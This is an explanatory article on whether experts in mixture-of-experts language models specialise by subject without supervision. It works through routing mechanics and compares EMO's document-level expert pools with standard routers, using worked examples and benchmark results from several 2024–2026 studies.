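# Whether experts specialise by domain without supervision in hierarchically routed mixture-of-experts models

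## How expert models route text, and what counts as unsupervised specialisation

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them run on any given piece of text. This lets engineers enlarge a model without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word. The design goes back to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991 and has become a standard architecture for large language models. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 104 billion of them to process each token.

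Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as code, medicine or law, although the name "expert" suggests it. Engineers usually train the experts together with the component that selects among them, mainly to predict the next token, and any division of labour is a by-product. Whether that division follows subjects is disputed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still call the nature of expert specialisation controversial in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. The question is more specific for models with two-level routing, which pick a group of experts and then single experts within it, because each group could plausibly specialise in a subject.

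### From tokens to experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In early layers the hidden state mostly reflects which token it is, while in later layers it also carries information about the surrounding text, so the same word has different hidden states in different contexts.

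Each layer works in two steps. Attention comes first and mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some normalisation, and writing $h$ for the hidden state that enters the layer:

$$u = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = u + \mathrm{FFN}(u)$$

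Inside the feed-forward network, a matrix turns the vector into a list of intermediate values, called neurons. A non-linear function transforms these values, and a second matrix turns them back into a vector of the original length.

In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that network with a set of smaller ones, called experts, which have the same structure but separate weights. In most designs, all tokens still share the same attention weights, so even a perfect "medical expert" would do only part of the model's processing of medical text. The experts in one layer also have no built-in link to those in the next, even when they have the same number.

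### How the router selects

The component that picks experts is the router. It is usually a single matrix with one row of learned numbers, $r_i$, for each of the $N$ experts. Given a token's hidden state $x$, the layer computes a score per expert, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, keeps the $k$ most probable experts, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those probabilities:

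$$s_i = r_i \cdot x$$

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

$$K = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the largest } p_i$$

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $y$ is what the layer adds to the token's vector.

In a toy example, the hidden state has only two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$, and the layer runs two of its four experts per token.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Probability | Runs? | Rescaled weight |
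|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 | yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.09 | no | – |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.03 | no | – |

Suppose expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 1). The layer's output is then 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) = (0.64, 0.24). The two weights sum to 0.88 because the other 12% of the probability went to experts that did not run. Many models rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, which gives (0.73, 0.27) here, but leaving them unscaled is also common. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts* that without rescaling, a token whose probabilities spread widely over the experts would get a weak output because most of the probability fell on experts that were not selected.

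Because the cut-off is hard, expert 3 contributes nothing to this token and is not trained on it. The router's only input is the hidden state, so it can separate medicine from law only if the hidden states of medical and legal tokens already point in different directions. If they do, an expert whose row points towards the medical side will receive medical tokens even though no one has labelled them by subject.

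Because hidden states change with context, the selection of experts does too. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in a coding passage. Largely the same experts processed the word in both passages in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Some designs have no learned router in the early layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the first several layers of those models assign experts by a fixed formula applied to the token's identity number. In those layers, context cannot affect the choice of experts, and the subject of the text affects it only by changing which words appear.

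The number of experts has grown quickly. The figures below come from the *Kimi K3* model card, Li's survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) and, for the OLMoE model, *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Year | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2024 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
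| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2024 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

The last column also serves as a baseline, because it is the share of any domain's tokens that an expert would receive if routing ignored the domain and used all experts equally.

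### Why training has to spread the load

Without a countermeasure, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a feedback loop in which an expert that gets slightly more tokens early on trains faster, so it gets higher scores and then still more tokens. Muennighoff's team trained a model without any countermeasure, and in its first layer all tokens initially went to one expert. A second expert later took over some of them, while the others stayed almost idle but still took up memory.

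Collapse wastes capacity and slows computation. The experts in a large model sit on different chips, and one overloaded chip can hold up a whole layer. Engineers therefore balance the load, either by penalising uneven use or by continually adjusting the routing scores.

If training demands even use of all experts within a batch of text that is mostly code, the code has to be spread across all of them. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested in 2024 that forcing roughly equal use could keep experts from specialising in domains, and might explain why earlier studies had found so little domain specialisation. The amount of text over which use must be even (the balancing scope) matters a good deal, and is covered in its own section below.

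### Flat routing, groups and shared experts

The toy layer above uses flat routing, in which the router chooses among all four experts at once. Two-level routing chooses a group of experts first, then experts within it. *Breaking the MoE LLM Trilemma* (2025) gives each group a prototype vector. The router compares the token with these vectors, keeps the best-matching group or groups (typically one), and then scores the experts inside.

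With the same numbers, suppose experts 1 and 3 form group A, experts 2 and 4 form group B, and each group's prototype is the average of its members' router rows. Group A scores 1 and group B scores 0, so the layer runs experts 1 and 3. It can't use expert 2, even though expert 2 is the second-best match in the whole layer. In exchange, the router makes fewer comparisons and the token is sent to fewer chips. If groups came to correspond to broad subjects, experts 1 and 3 could then divide the narrower tasks within their group's subject.

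Not every grouped model works this way. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) builds on designs in which each group typically sits on one device and the router chooses a fixed number of experts from every group. Every token therefore goes through every group, so no group can be reserved for a subject, even if the experts inside it specialise. DeepSeek-V3 restricted each token to experts on a limited number of machines, again to reduce network traffic, but *DeepSeek-V4* drops the restriction. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses a different kind of first stage, in which training picks one pool of experts per document and the router then chooses each token's experts from that pool.

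Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that all text needs some common knowledge, and that putting it in shared experts keeps many routed experts from each learning their own copy, which leaves them room for more specialised knowledge. They also split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them. Selecting two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and selecting eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion for the same computation.

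The case for small experts has held up better than the case for shared ones. When Muennighoff's team turned one of 32 experts into a shared expert, performance fell slightly, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE. Qwen3 also has none, but *DeepSeek-V4* keeps them. A shared expert cannot specialise by domain, so any count of domain experts covers only the routed ones.

### How much supervision is too much?

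"Without supervision" can mean more than one thing, and the difference lies in what training reveals about which texts belong together.

The most explicit signal is a domain label. BTX and FlexOlmo, two methods that Wang, Bhagia and Min discuss, divide the training text beforehand into subjects such as mathematics or code, train separate experts on each part and merge them into one model. These experts match domains because somebody sorted the data, so they show that domain experts are possible but not whether such experts arise without supervision.

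Document boundaries provide less information about domains than labels do. A document usually keeps to one subject, so requiring all its tokens to draw on the same pool of experts links tokens that probably share a domain, without anyone having to specify the domain or how many there are. Wang, Bhagia and Min call the boundaries a "weak supervisory signal", which seems right, because the model gets no labels but its training still encourages it to group text by document.

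In ordinary training, the router scores each token on its own, and nothing in the objective rewards routing tokens from the same document together. This is the only setting that is unsupervised in the strict sense. The router still has plenty of information about the subject, because attention has already mixed context into each hidden state and tracking the subject helps a model predict the next word. A claim that domain experts emerge "without supervision" may therefore be true in the loose sense that no labels were used, while providing little evidence that they emerge in the strict setting.

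Specialisation can still count as unsupervised if researchers use domain labels after training to measure it. To test whether an expert favours law, for example, they need to know which test documents are about law, but these labels do not affect the training signal.

### Three things "specialisation" can mean

The most common measure is how often the router selects an expert for a domain. Muennighoff and colleagues define the domain specialisation of expert $E$ for domain $D$ as

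$$\frac{\text{tokens from } D \text{ for which } E \text{ is among the top } k}{\text{all tokens from } D}$$

and compare it with the even share in the table above. In OLMoE that share is 12.5%. An expert that received 40% of legal tokens and 10% of everything else would be a legal specialist by this measure. The measure is cheap, since it needs only a log of the router's selections, and it is also the weakest of the three. Legal text is full of words like "plaintiff", and a router that sorted purely by word would produce a legal expert too. Muennighoff's team therefore compute the same kind of ratio for single vocabulary items.

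Router selections also don't show what an expert does with the tokens it receives. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may return a vector close to zero and so contribute almost nothing. A second meaning of specialisation is therefore that the computation inside the experts differs between domains. Zhou and colleagues measure this for each neuron by combining how strongly it responds, how much weight the router gave its expert, and how large a vector the neuron writes into the output. They then list the most important neurons for each domain. Across six models, the top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same domain and by 15–24% between different domains. Much of this organisation lies inside experts that serve several domains, so an expert that the router selects for both chemistry and chat can still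 use different neurons for each.

The third and most demanding meaning of specialisation is that a subset of experts is enough for a domain. Wang, Bhagia and Min test this by ranking the experts on a small sample from the domain, keeping the top-ranked ones in each layer, deleting the rest and measuring how much performance the model loses. The model may do badly even if the remaining experts had high selection rates. A medical question also contains prepositions, numbers and commas, and the medical experts may be of little use without the experts that handle those. A model can also do well without specialising if its experts are near-copies of one another, because almost any subset would then be enough. The test therefore needs a comparison with randomly chosen subsets, which Wang, Bhagia and Min include.

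All three also depend on whether the unit being tested is a single expert or a group. Li lists the choice of unit among the field's open questions and suggests that a single expert may not be a stable unit of meaning, while a set of experts that tend to fire together across layers might be. A model could therefore fail every test for single medical experts but still pass one for a group of experts that handle medical text together.

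### Neurons with several meanings, and a tool for separating them

Part of the evidence in this dispute comes from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. A basic difficulty in this field is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and chess notation. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions in its vectors. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so overlapping concepts seldom interfere with each other.

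A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that separates the overlapping directions. It rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses a version in which an encoder computes the long list, a cut-off keeps only the few largest entries, and training reduces the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing, called a feature, which they identify by reading the passages where the entry is largest.

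The method only partly fulfils that hope. Herbst and colleagues object that applying it to every layer of a model takes a great deal of computation, and they cite several studies of its limitations. The names that people or language models give to features are also interpretations. But the method does let researchers test whether the features that best predict an expert's selection are all about one subject or about many.

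### Four views

Researchers have drawn four different pictures from all this.

Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that standard training produces experts in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, but that domain experts emerge when training makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts.

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that no such constraint is necessary, because an ordinary router trained from scratch with many small experts already sends distinctive kinds of text, such as scientific papers and code, to particular experts.

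Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing just reflects which hidden states lie close together. In their view, a domain pattern appears where the hidden states happen to be arranged by domain, and routing patterns are often hard for people to interpret. Older sceptical work ties routing to individual words and syntax.

Lasy and colleagues propose that a typical expert specialises in a set of narrow, largely unrelated features, which makes the expert polysemantic, as a neuron can be.

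## The view that routing by document makes domain experts emerge

A medical article consists mostly of ordinary words. In standard training, the router can send "the" to one expert, a comma to another and "asthma" to a third, and the first two experts then also receive "the" and commas from recipes and court rulings. Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that a single task can therefore use every expert in the model. In EMO, all tokens in a document must share a limited pool of experts, so training fits those experts to everything in the document, including its grammar.

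Routing by document makes expert use more uniform within each document by design, so finding that uniformity is little evidence of domain specialisation. But it doesn't require two medical articles by different authors to use the same pool of experts. If they do, and cookery articles share a different pool, training has produced domain groups that nobody specified.

### How a document gets its pool

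In each layer, EMO's training procedure handles a document of $T$ tokens as follows.

1. The router computes a probability $p_{t,i}$ for every token $t$ and every routed expert $i$, as in flat routing.
2. The model averages each expert's probability over the whole document:

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,i}$$

3. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document expert pool, $P$.
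4. The model sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest, so that each token's probabilities sum to one again:

$$q_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{\sum_{j \in P} p_{t,j}} \quad \text{for } i \in P$$

5. Each token goes to the $k$ experts with the largest $q_{t,i}$.

Suppose a layer has five experts, a pool of three ($d = 3$) and two active experts per token ($k = 2$), and the whole document is "the patient coughed". The probabilities below are invented.

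| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Flat routing | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| patient | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| coughed | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 | | |

Experts 2, 3 and 4 have the highest averages and form the pool. Expert 1 is excluded, although it was the best match for "the". That word's probabilities for the pooled experts are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.60, so it goes to experts 4 and 2. Expert 2 also processes "patient" and "coughed", so training adjusts it on all three words. Under flat routing it would have processed only those two, and "the" would have gone to expert 1 in documents of every kind.

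Nothing in the procedure refers to medicine. The pool depends on the router's probabilities, which depend on the hidden states, so documents with similar hidden states tend to get overlapping pools. The experts in these pools then get better at that kind of text by training on more of it, which should raise their probabilities on such text. This feedback is a plausible reading of the algorithm, but Wang, Bhagia and Min did not measure it step by step. Training also has to keep the load even, and EMO needs the load to be even across many documents at once rather than within each small batch, for reasons given in the section on load balancing.

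The pool size $d$ sets how strict the constraint is. When $d = k$, the pool contains only as many experts as each token uses, so all tokens in the document go to the same experts and only the weights differ. In the example, with a pool of two, all three words would go to experts 2 and 3. When $d$ equals the number of routed experts, step 4 removes nothing and the result is ordinary flat routing.

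EMO draws the pool size $d$ at random for each document, with every size from 8 to 127 equally likely. A fixed size worked less well in a shorter test run on 130 billion tokens. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it kept 32 experts per layer, and 33.6% when it kept all 128. The model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% and 38.1% respectively, so it did better even with 32 experts, the size the fixed-pool model was trained for.

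The constraint is also fairly mild because pool sizes are random. The average pool holds about 67 experts, more than half of the layer, and only about one document in five gets a pool of 32 or fewer.

The same test runs compared models with and without a shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that a shared expert helps, but the scores are mixed. With a fixed pool of 32 experts, adding a shared one raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9% to 33.6% but slightly lowered the score of every smaller subset before fine-tuning (brief extra training on the task).

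The average in step 2 covers the whole document, including text after the token being routed. During training, the choice of pool can therefore pass a little information about later text to earlier tokens. When the trained model generates text, there is no complete document to average, so the router has to pick experts from the context so far.

### Earlier attempts to route whole texts

The strict version of the idea is older than EMO. *Beyond Distillation* (2021), a paper on machine translation, describes a router that averages a sentence's token vectors and sends the whole sentence to the same experts. EMO averages the router's probabilities instead of token vectors, and uses the average only to limit which experts are available when it routes each token.

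Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, tested whole-sequence routing in language models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each layer had four experts, two of them active, and each sequence was 1,024 tokens long. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Multilingual Wikipedia | English web text |
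|---|---|---|
| Each token routed separately | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Whole sequence routed together | 10.67 | 24.98 |
| Dense model with the same active parameters | 10.83 | 24.39 |

Routing whole sequences lost most of the benefit of extra experts. It performed only slightly better than the dense model on Wikipedia and worse on web text. The models did show some sensitivity to topic, however. When Fan and colleagues gave them questions from six MMLU subject areas, the choice of experts varied with the subject in a similar way whether the training text had been English or multilingual, which they call "weak" specialisation. The routers did not separate English, German and French, although these should be easier to tell apart than management and general facts.

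They also found that models with routers frozen at their random starting values did about as well as models with trained routers (10.60 against 10.67 on Wikipedia with sequence routing). This makes it harder to credit the router with learning the topics. The rest of the network apparently adapts its hidden states to whatever router it has.

Later authors have overstated this evidence. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites the study for the claim that sequence-level routing encourages experts to capture "domain-specific semantic concepts". The study supports a more modest claim, and its models had four experts per layer. EMO relaxed the constraint so that tokens in the same document could still use different experts, and tested this with far more experts and data.

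### What the constraint costs the full model

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while gradually shrinking the training updates. Each model has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts are active per token. The two models differ only in the training objective, so comparing them isolates its effect much better than comparing models from different companies would.

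With all experts available, they scored as follows (in per cent).

| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe EMO as matching the standard model, which is roughly right, but EMO is behind on four of the five rows. It was also behind on those four in the shorter runs on 130 billion tokens, and the gap on written answers was 1.8 points both times. A small, consistent loss in performance seems more likely than chance, and it occurs mostly on tasks where the model has to produce text rather than pick an option. The loss is still far smaller than the one Fan and colleagues found for strict sequence routing, although the two studies used different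 measures.

### Keeping a fraction of the experts

The main evidence for the view comes from deleting all but a domain's top-ranked experts. For each of 16 subject categories of MMLU, such as law, health and physics, Wang, Bhagia and Min ranked the experts by their average routing probability on example questions, and they averaged the results. The table gives MMLU accuracy without further training. Its middle row is from a test in their appendix, in which a standard model trained on a trillion tokens had the pool constraint only for the last 50 billion.

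| Experts kept per layer | 128 (all) | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 42.4 | 39.4 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 22.7 |
| Constraint added at the end | 42.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| EMO | 42.8 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |

With a quarter of their experts, EMO lost 1.4 points and the standard model lost 11.6. With an eighth, EMO lost 2.9 and the standard model lost 17.8. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the standard model did no better than that with an eighth of its experts. The full EMO model scored about 18 points above chance, so losing 2.9 points removed about a sixth of that margin.

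On GSM8K, where guessing does not help, EMO scored 12.2% with 16 experts per layer and 12.0% with all of them. The standard model fell from 13.9% to 4.9% after losing half of its experts. Fine-tuning improved both models, and with 16 experts EMO then scored 28.3% and the standard model 16.4%. One published example is a question about what Tom pays in a year for four $15 car washes a month. With 32 experts left, EMO correctly answered $720 and the standard model answered $60. With eight left, EMO answered $60, and the standard model produced a string of digits and equals signs.

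Redundancy among the experts cannot explain these results, because the performance of randomly chosen subsets soon fell to chance as the subsets shrank. The choice of ranking method does not explain them either. Wang, Bhagia and Min repeated the test with Easy-EP, a more elaborate method for choosing which experts to keep. It improved the performance of the standard model's larger subsets, but that of the smaller ones still collapsed, while EMO did well with either method.

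It is less certain that the subsets are specific to their subjects. A single prompt was enough to choose a good subset, but each MMLU prompt included five solved questions besides the one to answer, and each GSM8K prompt included eight. Including solved examples in the prompts used to choose experts sometimes improved results, even when the test questions came without any. Some of the selected experts may therefore be useful for exam questions in general. The published controls (random subsets and a second ranking method) do not test this, but running law questions on the subset chosen for biology would.

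MMLU's catch-all category, "other", provides some indirect evidence that EMO's subsets hold more than exam skills. In the 130-billion-token runs, the subsets did worse on "other" than models of the same size trained from scratch, but equalled or beat such models on the specific subjects. A subset that held only exam skills should have done about as well on "other" as on law. Wang, Bhagia and Min take the weak result as a sign that capabilities are localised, which is reasonable, but they also left the category out of their averages, which makes EMO's averages look better.

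### How unusual EMO's subsets are

Standard models, trained without EMO's constraint, can also have subsets of experts that depend on the domain. *KEEP* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using saliency, a score for how much each expert matters. The half of the experts with the highest saliency in a domain accounted for 92–98% of all saliency there and for less in other domains, though related domains shared more. The standard model in the table above fits this pattern, since it lost only three points on MMLU with half of its experts. EMO's real advantage begins when only a quarter of the experts are kept. Saliency is also an easier test than accuracy, because the experts that account for the remaining few per cent may include some that the model cannot do without.

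Keeping only a subset of experts tests whether it is enough for a domain, while removing it tests whether that domain depends on it more than other domains do. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran the removal test on Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. They picked six families of 16 experts, one each for maths, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, by how strongly routing favoured them for that area. They set two criteria for success before disabling any experts. Disabling a family had to damage its own area more than disabling random experts did, and the damage to any other area could be at most a third of the damage to its own.

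Only the Arabic family of experts passed the test on new text under a cautious statistical rule. Disabling it raised the model's average prediction error by 1.80 on Arabic, above the threshold of 0.64 set using random experts, and by 0.43 on English. The maths and code families also mattered to their own subjects, but the maths results changed with the measure used, and disabling the code experts hurt maths too much for the code family to pass. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because of its distinctive script and vocabulary, whereas maths, code and general reasoning share parts of the model.

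This fits the claim that standard training does not produce cleanly separable experts for code or maths, at least in one large model. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same team found that different languages and tasks used fairly distinct sets of experts, as earlier work had reported, so standard models may differ.

Nobody seems to have published the removal test for EMO, and EMO could fail it despite passing the subset test. A medical subset might be enough to answer medical questions while the full model also depends on it for legal ones. One result from Wang, Bhagia and Min suggests that the subsets are not fully independent. They fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but still scored lower than the subset alone. Their team released EMO, the standard model and the training code in May 2026, so outsiders can run these tests, but no independent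 replication seems to have appeared by early December.

### How quickly the domain groups form

The middle row of the MMLU table may be the most informative result in the paper. That row's model spent about 95% of its training as a standard model. With 32 experts it still scored 38.8%, closing three quarters of the gap between the standard model and EMO, and with 16 or eight experts it closed about 70%. Wang, Bhagia and Min understate this result when they write that the model "exhibits signs of modularity".

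Two explanations seem possible. Experts may change roles quickly under a new constraint, or the standard model's hidden states may already have separated the domains well, so that the router and experts only had to learn to use that separation. The second explanation would support the view that routing reflects the arrangement of the hidden states, because the pool constraint would then expose structure that ordinary training had built. The test does not distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that a model can acquire useful domain subsets even when training starts without document pools, although using them from the start gave better results at most sizes.

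### Whether the groups correspond to subjects

To see what the groups contain, Wang, Bhagia and Min recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents. They compressed each token's list of probabilities, sorted tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters, and had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write a short description of each cluster.

The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "copula verbs" (forms of "to be"), while EMO's clusters had labels such as "health, medical & wellness", "U.S. politics & elections" and "film, music, TV & book reviews". In a passage about abdominal exercises, most of EMO's tokens fell into the health cluster. The standard model's tokens were spread over many clusters, the largest of which was for possessives and definite articles, such as "your" and "the".

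The contrast is real but less sharp than these examples suggest. Source code had its own cluster in both models, with 3.1% of tokens in the standard model and 3.4% in EMO, so that cluster could form without EMO's constraint. The standard model also had a cluster for "abstract nouns & domain topics". EMO had one for sentence and paragraph endings and another for proper names and fragments of foreign languages. Several of its other clusters were types of text rather than subjects, such as personal blogs, forum metadata and web forms. An AI tool wrote the cluster descriptions from samples, so they may make a mixed cluster sound more coherent than it is.

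One cluster in EMO held only the first token of each document, which the model has to process without context. The routing then usually settled into a pattern that often stayed stable for the rest of the document. The router has therefore learned to choose a group of experts from very little text, as it must in use, when there is no finished document to average over. One word is hardly enough to identify the subject firmly, though, so it would be useful to know how often the early choice is wrong and whether the model corrects it.

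A larger test used categories defined independently of the model. WebOrganizer is a collection of web documents sorted into 24 domains, such as health, religion, and crime and law. Using 20 million of these documents, Wang, Bhagia and Min calculated how strongly the router favoured each expert, on average, in each domain. They compared the resulting profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles with identical proportions and 0 for profiles with no expert in common. Most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO the scores were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related domains had more similar profiles than unrelated ones.

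This is the best evidence that different documents on one subject come to use the same experts, because the averages cover many documents and the domain labels were not used in training. It is weaker evidence that the standard model lacks domain structure, because high cosine similarity can hide clear preferences. If one domain divides its tokens over four experts as 40, 20, 20 and 20%, and another as 20, 40, 20 and 20%, each domain uses one expert twice as much as the other domain does, yet their similarity is 0.86. Common words also enter every profile, so a model that routed "the" to the same expert everywhere would show high similarity even if it separated technical terms by subject.

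In both models, the first layers showed little domain structure and the later layers showed more. This would be expected if the subject becomes available to the router only as attention gathers context. An average over all layers would therefore understate the specialisation in either model.

### Whether document boundaries are supervision

Wang, Bhagia and Min call document boundaries a weak supervisory signal, but they also describe the domain specialisation as emerging without explicit supervision. The abstract of Min's invited talk at ICLR 2026, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, describes the approach, then named ModMoE, as "self-supervised" and "without human priors". *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* also uses "self-supervised" for routing whole sequences without task labels.

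There is a good case for calling the method "self-supervised", which usually means that the training signal comes from the data itself, as in predicting the next word. Web pages and articles already come as separate documents, so nobody has to annotate them. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute behind EMO, contrasts EMO with Ai2's earlier system FlexOlmo, whose structure was only as good as the categories people had drawn up in advance. One of EMO's clusters contains spam, adult content, gambling and other low-quality text, a category that someone listing subjects beforehand might well have left out.

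"Without human priors" goes too far, however. People decide what belongs in a document, and they usually keep an article about asthma separate from a recipe. EMO's routing also relies on the assumption that tokens from one document should share experts. This assumption names no domain, but it is still a human choice about how to organise the model. It fits some texts poorly, because a news digest or a long forum thread can cover several subjects, which then have to share one pool of experts.

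"Weakly supervised" is the more useful description of EMO when the question is whether domain experts arise on their own. Standard models usually see a marker between documents, so they can learn about document boundaries too. EMO adds pressure to use those boundaries in routing. With that pressure, domain groups formed without domain labels. But the EMO paper's own standard model, trained on the same text without it, had mostly word-level clusters and lost most of its ability when reduced to a quarter of its experts.

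## The view that ordinary routers already sort text by domain

The standard model in the EMO experiments grouped tokens mostly by type of word, but other models with ordinary routers show clear domain preferences. Muennighoff and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models specialise by domain, and several teams have since tested this by changing or removing the experts that the router seems to favour for a domain.

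On this view, hidden states already carry enough information about a text's subject for an ordinary router to use, and a layer with 64 or more small experts has room to send different kinds of text to different experts. If this is right, a document pool like EMO's strengthens specialisation that would form without it.

### Two ways to count selections

Muennighoff and colleagues start from the domain and ask what share of its tokens goes to a given expert. Lasy and colleagues start from the expert. They take the share of its tokens that come from one labelled corpus and divide it by that corpus's share of all the text. The two measures are closely related, because for any expert $E$ and domain $D$

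$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E)}$$

The left side is the second measure, and $P(E \mid D)$ is the first. If the load is perfectly even, $P(E)$ equals the even share (12.5% in OLMoE), and both measures give the same multiple of chance.

They can still leave very different impressions. Suppose an expert receives 40% of legal tokens and 10% of all others, and legal text makes up 5% of the corpus. The expert then handles 11.5% of all tokens, and a legal token is 3.5 times as likely to reach it as the average token. Yet only 17% of the tokens it processes are legal, so an expert can have a strong preference for a domain and still get most of its training from other text.

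Lasy and colleagues also warn that a few experts with striking preferences are only illustrations, and that the distribution over the whole layer matters more.

### The evidence from 2024

In OLMoE, the most extreme expert, in the first layer, received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. On C4, a general collection of web pages, the load was much more even. Scientific papers contain "the" and "of" as often as other prose does, so a router that depended on the word alone seems unlikely to produce this contrast.

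The division also formed early. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the router's selections already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% for random routing. After 40% of training, up to about 80% matched.

Muennighoff's team then measured the share of each vocabulary item's occurrences that went to a given expert, counting only the top-scoring expert for each token. Chance alone would give a share of 1.6%. One expert in a middle layer received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of "Quran". Another received 91% of "brother" and 70% of "wife", and was among that layer's three most active experts on books. A third seemed to specialise in measurements such as "GHz", which might explain why scientific papers and code often used the same experts there. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word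 it had just read.

The team concluded that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked, since domains use different words. Separate controls are therefore needed to tell how much of the pattern in these counts goes beyond vocabulary. The pattern did not appear in Mixtral, whose experts stayed close to their even share of 25% in every domain. The team suggested that this may be because Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one dense network.

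The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) makes a more controlled comparison between two models with 16 billion parameters each. One was penalised for uneven expert use within each sequence, while the other balanced the load only over a whole batch. For each of three domains in the Pile, a public collection of text sorted by source, the report divides each expert's actual load by the load it would have if all experts were used equally. The second model showed stronger domain patterns across all layers.

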